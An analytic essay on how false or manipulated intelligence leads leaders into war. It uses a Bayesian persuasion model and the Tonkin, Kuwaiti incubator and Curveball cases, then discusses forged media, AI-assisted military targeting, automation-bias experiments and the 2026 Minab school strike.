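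Now replace the judge with the president, and the prosecutor with an intelligence chief who wants a strike whether or not the threat is real. Before he hears any report, the president gives an attack a probability of μ₀, which is called his prior. It is below his threshold t, so with no report he waits. The chief designs a reporting rule, π, which fixes how likely each report is in each situation:

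π(alarm | attack) = 1

π(alarm | no attack) = q

The vertical bar means "given". The alarm always sounds if an attack is coming and sounds with probability q if no attack is coming. If the alarm doesn't sound, the president hears an all-clear.

When the alarm sounds, the president revises his estimate by Bayes's rule, dividing the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm. His new estimate, called the posterior, is

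μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀) × q).

More false alarms produce more strikes for as long as the president still acts on them. The chief therefore raises q until the posterior has fallen exactly to t, where the president is indifferent. The model assumes that he then does what the chief wants. Setting the posterior equal to t gives

q = μ₀ × (1 − t) / (t × (1 − μ₀)).

The president strikes whenever the alarm sounds, and the probability of that is

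μ₀ + (1 − μ₀) × q = μ₀ / t.

The chief has raised the chance of a strike from zero to μ₀ / t, the president's prior divided by his threshold, and no other rule could raise it further. A rational president's posteriors must average to his prior across all the reports he might hear, because if he expected the evidence to raise his estimate, he should have raised it already. He strikes only when his posterior is at least t. If he struck with probability greater than μ₀ / t, these posteriors would push the average above his prior.

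Suppose the prior is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, which makes q one ninth. In 1,000 crises, the threat is real 100 times and false 900 times. If the chief always reported the truth, the president would strike only in the 100 real cases. Instead, the chief also sounds the alarm in 100 of the false cases, so the president strikes 200 times, and half of the strikes are wrong. If fear of waiting lowers the president's threshold to 0.25, the chief can sound the alarm in a third of the false cases. The president then strikes 400 times, and three quarters of the strikes are wrong.

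The president gets no benefit from the designed alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, where the two mistakes are equally bad, ignoring it leaves 100 attacks unanswered and obeying it leads to 100 wrong strikes. At 0.25, an unanswered attack is three times as bad as a wrong strike, so 100 unanswered attacks are as bad as the 300 wrong strikes he would make by obeying. But he is no worse off than if he had heard nothing, and neither is any rational person who knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that where persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason.

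The alarm also never misses a real attack. An inspector who counted only missed attacks would think that the system was perfect.

In this pure form, the chief does not manipulate the president, because he exploits no fault in the president's thinking. When the alarm sounds, the president correctly thinks there is an even chance of an attack. The chief begins to manipulate him if he lowers the threshold by stirring up exaggerated fear or hides how the alarm works.

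### Hidden rules, cheap talk and rival sources

Few presidents know how often their warning services raise false alarms. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the president thinks the alarm sounds in one ninth of false cases, but it actually sounds in a third. He will strike in 400 of the 1,000 crises, believing each time that he has an even chance of being right, when he is right only one time in four. If he trusted the alarm completely, the chief could sound it every time and get 1,000 strikes, 900 of them wrong. The limit of μ₀ / t holds only if the president knows the rule. Someone who corrupts the data behind an alarm can also change the rule without even the chief noticing. A president would work out the true rate after seeing the results of hundreds of strikes, but no president faces that many such crises.

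The prosecutor in the model also cannot alter or hide a result once he has it. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is fairly realistic in court, because the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. A fixed rule in warning software might constrain an intelligence chief in a similar way, if nobody can override it. Kamenica (2019) explains that the outcomes are the same even if the sender can withhold findings, as long as he first publicly chooses how much he will learn and the listener can verify what he reveals.

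An adviser who talks to the president in private has no such constraints. He can say anything without penalty, whatever he knows. Economists call this "cheap talk", and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic analysis of it in 1982. If the adviser wants a strike in every case, he will say whatever produces one. A rational president will realise this and ignore him, so the chance of a strike drops from 20% back to zero. The president can learn something from the adviser only if their interests partly coincide. An adviser who wants war may therefore have more influence over a rational leader if he gives up the freedom to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender in their model gains at least as much as he would under any other rules of communication, provided that both sides are rational and start from the same prior.

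The Soviet warning to Egypt was close to cheap talk. Nasser could not see how Soviet intelligence had reached its conclusion, and similar warnings in October 1966 and February 1967 had been false. He still had some reason to take it seriously, since the Soviets had armed Egypt and would lose prestige if Israel defeated it. Receiving the warning through three channels should have added little to his confidence, because the information in all three came from Moscow.

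The result can change if another adviser opposes strikes and can investigate whatever he likes. If the chief's alarm leaves the president exactly at his threshold for striking, this rival needs to add only a little doubt to make him wait. The chief then does best with an alarm that sounds only for real attacks, because the rival cannot undermine it. The president strikes in 100 of 1,000 crises, each time in response to a real attack.

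But a weaker check may achieve nothing. Suppose independent observers can disprove half of all false threats, and the chief knows this. At a prior of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, he lets the alarm sound in 200 false cases instead of 100. The observers expose 100 of them, which leaves 100 real threats and 100 false ones, so the president still strikes 200 times. The chief can offset the observers' effect completely unless they catch more than eight in nine false threats. In practice he may not know what they can see, which makes independent confirmation more useful than this calculation suggests.

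### How real leaders differ from the model

Many people also misjudge evidence in ways that a rational president would not. Told that an alarm has never missed an attack, they may treat it as nearly infallible even though half of its warnings are false, because they forget how rare attacks are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. If the president makes this mistake, the chief gains much the same advantage as he would by hiding the rule, even though the president has all the figures he needs.

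*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses cases in which a leader starts with a different prior from the people who brief him. Suppose the threat is real in 10% of crises but the president believes it is real in 30%, and he will strike if he thinks the threat is at least 50% likely to be real. Like the judge, he will act on an alarm that sounds in every real case and in three sevenths of false ones. He will strike about 486 times in 1,000 crises, and roughly four fifths of those strikes will be wrong. He knows the rule for sounding the alarm and reasons correctly from it, but he was too suspicious of his neighbour to begin with.

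Studies of ordinary people also suggest that existing beliefs matter a great deal. Lahmann (2024), in *AI in the age of distrust*, finds very little evidence that misleading information campaigns change what people do. New information seems likely to influence people only if it connects to convictions they already hold. Leaders may differ because they have staff to check claims, but the Soviet officials' account of their own mistake in 1967 fits this pattern well.

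The model also requires a list of everything that might be true. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expects that in most real cases nobody could write one. The imaginary president has only two possibilities to consider: an attack is coming or it isn't. But in May 1967 Israel might have been planning an invasion, a limited raid, a bluff or nothing at all, and each called for a different response.

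Nasser escalated in steps rather than making a single choice between striking and waiting. He mobilised, then removed the peacekeepers, then closed the gulf. Mobilising required little evidence because he could still reverse it. Parker points out that on 15 or 16 May Egypt could have announced that its troops had deterred Israel, and ended the crisis with credit. After Nasser closed the gulf, backing down would have been humiliating, and Israel had a much stronger reason to attack. A warning that justifies only a cautious first step can start a leader on a course he might have rejected if he had foreseen all of it.

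## How governments and publics have been led into war

The false warning Nasser received in 1967 came from a foreign ally. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson bombed North Vietnam in reply to an attack that never happened, relying on false reports from American sailors and codebreakers.

### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the Maddox, an American destroyer, in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats this attack as certain. Two nights later the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported a second attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases, and on 7 August Congress passed a resolution that gave him legal cover to use whatever force he wanted in Southeast Asia.

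Nobody attacked the ships on the second night. The North Vietnamese navy spent it trying to salvage two boats damaged in the first battle. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, by the historian Robert Hanyok, reconstructs the events from 122 intelligence reports in the files of his employer, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

The mistake began when US Marines at Phu Bai in South Vietnam intercepted a message telling some boats to get ready for "military operations" that night. The message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase can also mean a voyage. The Marines sent a top-priority warning that North Vietnam might be about to attack the destroyers. A navy station in the Philippines read the same message as an order to refuel a damaged boat. Because refuelling is not urgent, the station sent its report at a lower priority, and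 it came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, did not know that the warning was an interpretation. His crews were expecting an attack when blotches appeared on their radar in rough seas. The Turner Joy fired over 300 rounds, and the ships swerved to avoid what sounded like more than two dozen torpedoes but turned out to be the noise of their own rudders. James Stockdale, a navy pilot overhead, saw "nothing but black sea and American firepower". Within an hour of the last shots, Herrick reported that the action left "many doubts".

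Johnson approved the air strikes within about three hours of the end of the supposed battle. Roughly half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation that seemed to remove the doubts. In it, a North Vietnamese unit reported shooting down two planes and added that "we had sacrificed two ships". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, met the military chiefs that afternoon, and they settled on five reasons for believing the attack had happened, two of which came from this translation.

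The translation was badly wrong. Someone at the NSA had joined two separate messages, the first of which was probably about the battle of 2 August. The NSA wrote "two ships" where the navy station had written "two comrades". The time on the message also showed that the North Vietnamese composed it at about the moment the destroyers opened fire, too early to report the result. By Hanyok's timetable, the translation cannot have prompted Johnson's decision to strike, although Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes without the intercepts. The translation may have kept Johnson from reversing his decision, since the order to carry out the strikes did not go to the Pacific command until that evening.

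Several people had reasons to doubt that the attack had happened. Some NSA linguists were unsure whether the translated message referred to that night, and one remembered the choice as a kind of coin toss. Ray Cline, a deputy director of the CIA, later said that his people knew the navy's information was bad but had instructions to give the facts "with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence". Over the next few days the NSA issued summaries that supported the claim of an attack, and in October it compiled a chronology that used six of the 59 relevant reports. Hanyok calls this deliberate, but he found no conspiracy and no proof that the White House had pressed the NSA for a particular answer. He thinks the staff believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it, like the adviser who hides an aid worker's report because he is sure the aid worker is lying.

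In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, accepted that there had been no attack but denied that the agency had skewed the intelligence. He pointed out that it had sent its individual reports to the CIA and the Pentagon, that the chronology was for internal use, and that Johnson knew about the doubt over "comrades". These are fair points. Giles also claimed that the agency consistently treated the intercepts as inconclusive from 5 August, but its third summary that week described them as showing "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought American destroyers. A busy official was much more likely to read that sentence than the dozens of reports behind it.

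Giles argues more persuasively that the original warning was prudent, because a commander would rather prepare for an attack that never comes than be surprised by a real one. It should take little evidence to put a crew on alert and much more to bomb another country, but officials in Washington also used the same warning as evidence for bombing.

Congress knew less than the president. McNamara assured the Senate that the navy's patrols had no connection with South Vietnamese commando raids on the North. The patrols and raids had separate commanders, but the Pentagon ran both, the patrol was collecting information useful for the raids, and another raid was under way on the night of 4 August. Senators who voted for the resolution therefore had a false picture of both the attack and what might have provoked one.

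Without the second report, Johnson would probably not have bombed North Vietnam that week, since he had answered the real attack of 2 August with only a warning and a reinforced patrol. But a State Department official had drafted the resolution in June, and Johnson had shelved it only because he wanted to look moderate before the November election. He would have had other chances to use it. On 18 September two more destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The military chiefs prepared a strike but first had the area searched for wreckage. The searchers found none, and Johnson ordered no strike. His next big escalation followed a real attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965.

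### The incubator story

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. On 10 October a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl, who gave only the name Nayirah, told a group of American congressmen that she had volunteered at the al-Addan hospital. She said Iraqi soldiers had taken 15 babies out of incubators there and left them "on the cold floor to die".

Investigators from Middle East Watch, part of Human Rights Watch, went to Kuwait in March 1991, as soon as the Iraqis had left. *Kuwait's Stolen Incubators* (1992) reports their findings. Al-Addan hospital still had its incubators, about 25 of them, and doctors there denied the story. The country's main maternity hospital could account for all of its roughly 90, some of which staff had hidden from the Iraqis. The story may have begun with the burial of 30 infants in one day, 24 August, which appears in cemetery records. Nineteen of them had died before the invasion,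 and their bodies had remained in morgues because families had fled.

Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, had organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing for a lobby group that got about 95% of its money from the Kuwaiti government. According to MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992), the firm had apparently tested various horror stories on focus groups and found that this one aroused the most emotion. The firm denied any wrongdoing and kept insisting that the story was true. Middle East Watch could not establish whether the people who first spread it believed it. Some of them did try to keep doubts quiet. Kuwaiti health workers said that groups linked to the government had told them not to speak publicly unless they would confirm the deaths.

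By the end of the year the story seemed to have several independent sources. An orthodontist who presented himself as a surgeon told the UN Security Council that he had supervised the burial of 120 newborns, but he had not examined the bodies. Amnesty International published a figure of 312 deaths from an anonymous witness, who later denied giving that number. Both men were senior figures in the Kuwaiti Red Crescent, and the orthodontist also worked for the government. Much of the apparent confirmation came from one interested party, as with the Soviet warning that reached Nasser by three routes.

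Simple arithmetic would have exposed the exaggeration. All of Kuwait had about 200 incubators, and at the maternity hospital perhaps a fifth of them were in use. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted in a sceptical article that a large Los Angeles hospital had 13, but the article appeared on 17 January, five days after Congress had voted for war. Amnesty withdrew its claim that spring.

President George H. W. Bush referred to the incubators repeatedly, and several senators gave them as a reason for supporting the war. The Senate authorised force by 52 votes to 47, so three senators could have defeated the resolution by changing sides. This does not show that Nayirah's testimony caused the Gulf War, because the senators who cited the incubators may have made up their minds for other reasons. Iraq really had invaded Kuwait and killed hundreds of people there. The president also insisted that he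 did not need Congress's permission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* judges that he would probably have gone to war even if he had lost the vote, because he had already assembled an international coalition.

The evidence that the incubator story influenced politicians may be better for Australia. Middle East Watch cites reports that the story changed the minds of several Labor senators, who reluctantly backed their prime minister's plan to join the coalition.

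The dispute in late 1990 was mostly about whether to keep waiting for economic sanctions to work. The story about dead babies made waiting feel intolerable, which raised the apparent harm of waiting (W) in the action threshold. It did not change the probabilities, because it made Iraq no more or less likely to leave.

### Curveball and Iraq's weapons

In the months before the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments told their publics that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones. In 2005, a commission set up by President George W. Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons, as the Arms Control Association reports.

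The claim about biological weapons depended mainly on one man, whom the intelligence services called Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) collects the declassified record. CBS News identified Curveball as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi who asked for asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he knew of mobile biological weapons factories. The Germans gave his reports to the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which shared them with the CIA. He spoke English and Arabic, the Germans wrote his words down in German, and the Americans translated them back into English. The only American official who met him before the war suspected he was an alcoholic and was unsure he was who he claimed to be.

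CIA officers argued about Curveball for months. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European operations, says a German official privately warned him about Curveball in autumn 2002. His colleague Margaret Henoch asked the Germans to vouch for the information, and they refused. But the CIA's weapons analysts had already used it in a major assessment that October, and they criticised their colleagues for questioning it. The two sides met in December but could not agree.

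On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council and added that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness. Powell had spent days at CIA headquarters checking each claim, because he wanted to use only solid ones. The checking did not help much, because the CIA officials he consulted had accepted the story and none of them told his staff about the dispute elsewhere in the agency.

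Accounts still conflict over who at the top of the CIA knew of the doubts about Curveball. Drumheller says he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and the director, George Tenet, by telephone on the night before the speech. McLaughlin denied knowing of any serious doubt. Tenet remembered the call but said he had only wanted a phone number. A letter from the head of German intelligence reached CIA headquarters in December, but Tenet says nobody passed it on to him. Prados finds the denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence, which includes emails and a memo by McLaughlin's assistant. Even if the denials are true, the CIA let the secretary of state rely on Curveball although several of its staff distrusted him.

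A single vivid source can also distort judgements on other subjects. The commission found that Curveball had influenced assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. An ambiguous photograph of a chemical plant looks more sinister to analysts who already believe the country is hiding germ factories on lorries.

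Openly doubting him remained risky after the invasion. Two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" over his reliability, according to a passage deep in the commission's report that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted. The commission nonetheless found no evidence that politics had shaped the intelligence. It acknowledged, in a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, that it had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the assessments. Its report therefore cannot settle whether White House pressure was part of the problem, a shortcoming criticized in the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005).

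Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 and could also examine the politicians' role. It found that ministers had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". In the foreword to a government dossier of September 2002, Prime Minister Tony Blair called Iraq a current and serious threat to Britain. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* explains that Blair sincerely believed this, but that the Joint Intelligence Committee had judged Iraq's aims to be regional and domestic. The committee never made clear to him that the evidence for continued weapons production fell short of proof. Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government* quotes the inquiry's finding that nobody examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. Because officials never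 considered this possibility, weighing the evidence more carefully would not have led them to it.

Curveball deceived the Germans, and through them the Americans. The conduct of political leaders is harder to classify. A prime minister who overstates a danger he believes in misleads people about the strength of the evidence, though he is not lying about the danger. If he does this because an honest account would not convince them, he is manipulating them.

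### Whether the falsehoods caused the wars

Chaim Kaufmann, a political scientist, argued in 2004 that the Iraq war was a case of threat inflation, in which officials make claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, or accept weak evidence of danger while demanding much stronger evidence of safety. In theory, open debate in a democracy should weed out such claims. Kaufmann thought it failed to do so in 2002 and 2003 because the government controlled the secret intelligence and the president had special authority on foreign affairs. The press, the opposition and outside experts did too little to compensate, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left the public frightened.

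Paul Pillar, who had coordinated American intelligence assessments on the Middle East, argued in a 2006 article that the Bush administration had decided on war for other reasons and used the intelligence to justify it. The dates give his argument some support, because the Iraq Inquiry found that the American government turned to regime change in Iraq after the fall of the Taliban in November 2001, almost a year before the CIA's main assessment of Iraqi weapons.

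Pillar explains why the president wanted a war, while Kaufmann explains why so many other people went along with it, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to. Kaufmann's account would still hold if Bush had made up his mind before reading any reports. The two accounts disagree only if the president could have invaded without the support that the claims helped him win.

Votes in legislatures are poor evidence on this point because, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, presidents who expect to lose a vote on war do not ask for one. Without the incubator story, Bush might have lost in the Senate, or he might have foreseen the loss and not asked Congress to vote. In 1964 the attack report made it politically safe for Johnson to introduce a resolution he had been holding back. The NSA's own accounts of that episode give the intercepts different weight in his two decisions. Giles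 quotes McNamara as saying in 1968 that they were "not the deciding factor" in the air strikes, while a separate NSA history states that they were the main basis for Johnson's approach to Congress. A president may need much more evidence to win others' support than to act on his own authority.

The United States would probably have invaded Iraq without Curveball's claims, and quite possibly with a weaker case on the other weapons too. It is less certain that Britain would have joined. Blair wanted to support the Americans, but he had based his public argument on disarmament, and many members of his party opposed the war. An honest account of the evidence might have lost him enough votes in the House of Commons to keep British troops out.

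Kaufmann's argument also depends on false beliefs affecting how much the public supports a war. In 2004, the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested a similar idea by asking Americans how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq and then telling some of them, chosen at random, the correct number. Learning it made little or no difference to their support for the war. But by then the war was more than a year old and most people had taken sides. A shocking report in the first days of a crisis may well have more effect.

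Corrections seem to work best on people who were already suspicious. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues asked people in the United States, Australia and Germany about news reports from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, including some that the media had retracted. Australians and Germans who knew about a retraction believed the report less, but Americans who knew about it did not. The researchers linked this difference to greater suspicion of the official motives for the war in Australia and Germany. The study compared whole countries and measured belief rather than support for force, so it provides little evidence about how many people a false report could win over to a war.

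### Forged messages and fabricated video

Intelligence agencies and public relations firms need time and money to produce a convincing falsehood, but the man who rang Zardari in 2008 needed only a telephone. The internet has since made forgery even easier.

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The site attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left that office seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry answered that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. Asif could have found the error with a single search. Because he replied in public, the Israelis could correct him within a day or so. If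 he had instead quietly passed the story to his generals, he might have stayed wrong for longer.

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers put a fabricated video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. In it he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video failed partly because it was crude, with a head that did not fit the body and a voice that sounded wrong. The Ukrainian government had also warned the public two weeks earlier to expect this kind of forgery, and Zelensky, who was appearing in real videos every day, quickly posted another to deny it. Even if the imitation had been perfect, most soldiers would have waited for someone to confirm the order, because they take their orders from commanders.

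Conditions were better for forgers during the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The audience wanted to believe the news, nobody had prepared it for fakes, and it was unlikely to trust an enemy's denial. Several Indian news outlets repeated a doctored video in which a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Indian television channels also falsely reported that the Indian navy had attacked the port of Karachi. These reports may have made it harder to win public support for a ceasefire, since people who think their side is winning see less reason to stop. But there is no good evidence that any of them changed a decision about using force.

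Claims that disinformation influenced people sometimes rest only on how much of it circulated. Lahmann gives the example of a journalist who concluded from the large amount of pro-Russian disinformation before Slovakia's 2024 election that Russia had "just helped swing a European election".

### The cases that nobody remembers

Each of the three best-known falsehoods followed something real: an attack two days earlier, an invasion, or Iraq's proven use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. This made the false claims easy to believe and made doubters look naive. A navy translator, a Kuwaiti doctor and a CIA officer each already had good evidence against one of the claims, but that evidence did not reach the people who were about to vote or give an order.

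However, these cases are famous because a war followed and investigators later exposed the falsehood, two things that very rarely happen together. Hardly anyone remembers the second false alarm in the Gulf of Tonkin, in September 1964, because searchers found no wreckage and no bombing followed. Researchers who looked only at wars would conclude that false reports nearly always lead to war, but most of the false reports that have reached governments probably led to nothing.

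Whether a falsehood is exposed also depends on the country. The United States released most of the Tonkin intercepts about 40 years later, and Britain published its Iraq findings 13 years after the invasion. Governments that hold no inquiries may have started wars on reports that nobody has shown to be false. A falsehood that helps start a popular, successful war also attracts fewer investigators than one that precedes a disaster.

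Studying only exposed lies can teach people to doubt too much. During the First World War, Britain and France claimed that German soldiers had bayoneted Belgian babies, and later admitted this was false. Middle East Watch believes that the memory of such stories made people more sceptical of reports about the Nazi death camps a generation later.

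## Software that recommends targets and the people who approve them

Colin Powell spent days checking the claims in a single speech about Iraq. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Nobody could have given each target the same attention, and officers relied on software to gather evidence and suggest what to attack.

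The main American program is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that it combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources, and that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. The system can suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend munitions, but a commander still decides whether to strike.

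### How software shapes a decision it does not make

Suppose software gives an officer a list of 200 buildings at the start of his shift, and he may approve or reject each one. The software's selection already limits what he will think about, and he will probably assume that each building is listed for a good reason. That assumption is sensible if 199 of the last 200 recommendations were sound, but it will mislead him about the unsound one.

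The order of the list can also mislead. Software may rank targets by military importance, so that a missile depot comes above a barracks. A tired officer can easily mistake a high rank for strong evidence that the building is a depot, when the rank only reflects how much a strike would achieve if it is one.

Confidence scores can lead to a similar mistake. A score of 95% may measure only how closely a picture of a building resembles pictures of barracks, but people may read it as the chance that the building is a legitimate target. Even an accurate score may cover only one step of the reasoning. For example, software can correctly match a building to a database entry that is ten years out of date.

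Designers and commanders also choose what happens if the officer does nothing. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

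Time may be the tightest limit on how carefully officers can check recommendations. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations needs about five and a half hours without a break. At ten minutes each, the same list would take about 167 hours, which is a full eight-hour shift for 21 people. An officer can do little more than read the summary in 20 seconds, while ten minutes is enough to compare an old satellite image with a new one and look up the address.

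A long list of targets is also almost certain to contain errors, even if errors are rare. If 1% of the entries in a database are wrong, a list of 50 targets drawn from it probably contains no mistakes, while a list of 1,000 contains about ten. Hiring more reviewers would help, but armies buy this software partly to need fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Some of the people the army no longer needs would have looked at the evidence themselves.

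### Experiments on automation bias

In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested automation bias, or undue trust in a machine, by putting volunteers in charge of a simulated armed drone. The volunteers saw eight pictures, each for less than a second, with symbols marking the people in them as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and the volunteers could change their minds. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

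When the robot disagreed, volunteers reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about half the time. They probably took the task seriously, because the researchers had shown them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians and urged them to treat it as real. But they could not look at the symbol again, and someone who half remembers a picture has good reason to listen to a second opinion if he believes it is based on better information. Nothing in the task let the volunteers find out that the robot's opinion was not based on better information.

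Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, using a task in which participants could check the advice they received. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If ministers follow the same pattern, those who have just started using chatbots may need more protection than those who have never used them.

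Soldiers might behave differently from the public, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which its advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjustment for differences between the groups.

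Military training may explain this gap, but the two groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. People who are guessing have no reason to resist advice, but the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so their answers may not show how officers would behave weeks into a war.

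Far fewer people made mistakes by following the machine here than in Holbrook's experiments, most likely because they could compare the aircraft with the guide. That is encouraging only if real officers can make a similar comparison. An officer who approves a building as a target from a file usually can't see inside it, so their situation is closer to that of Holbrook's volunteers.

People can also trust software too little, which is usually called algorithm aversion. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They report that in their own experiment, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public in 45.1%. Among the cadets, that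 would make distrust more than ten times as common as overtrust.

Those last figures are probably much too high. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four ninths of all rounds came with AI advice, so there were about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer when the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting the advice. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how many people refuse good advice than of who follows bad advice.

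The study also did not test how people respond when software fails to raise an alarm, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. In a war, an officer may approve a target mainly because the software shows no warning.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, reports that teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said that their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

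The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological army, and still stood less than 100 yards from the base. A wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. The school had a website and was active on social media.

American target records still described it as a military building. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but it was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule,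 and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing faults in 2020.

The base may also have received little attention because it was a naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, had historically focused more on Iran's missiles than its navy. When President Trump made the navy a main target of the war, officers needed information that analysts had had little reason to keep up to date.

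The military missed other chances to find the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. American doctrine also offers vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

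The Pentagon keeps a separate list of places that its forces must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that staff knew this list was out of date. The office was updating the list until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's size and the work stopped.

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, spent months identifying the victims from public information. It named 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and put the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths soon after the attack, though some later reports give that as the number of children killed.

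A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) gives at least 156 dead in its account of the findings, while *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives 157, including 123 children, the same as Airwars. The mission's conclusion that the missile was aimed at the school fits the evidence about the database. Whoever approved the target probably meant to hit that building and was wrong about what it was.

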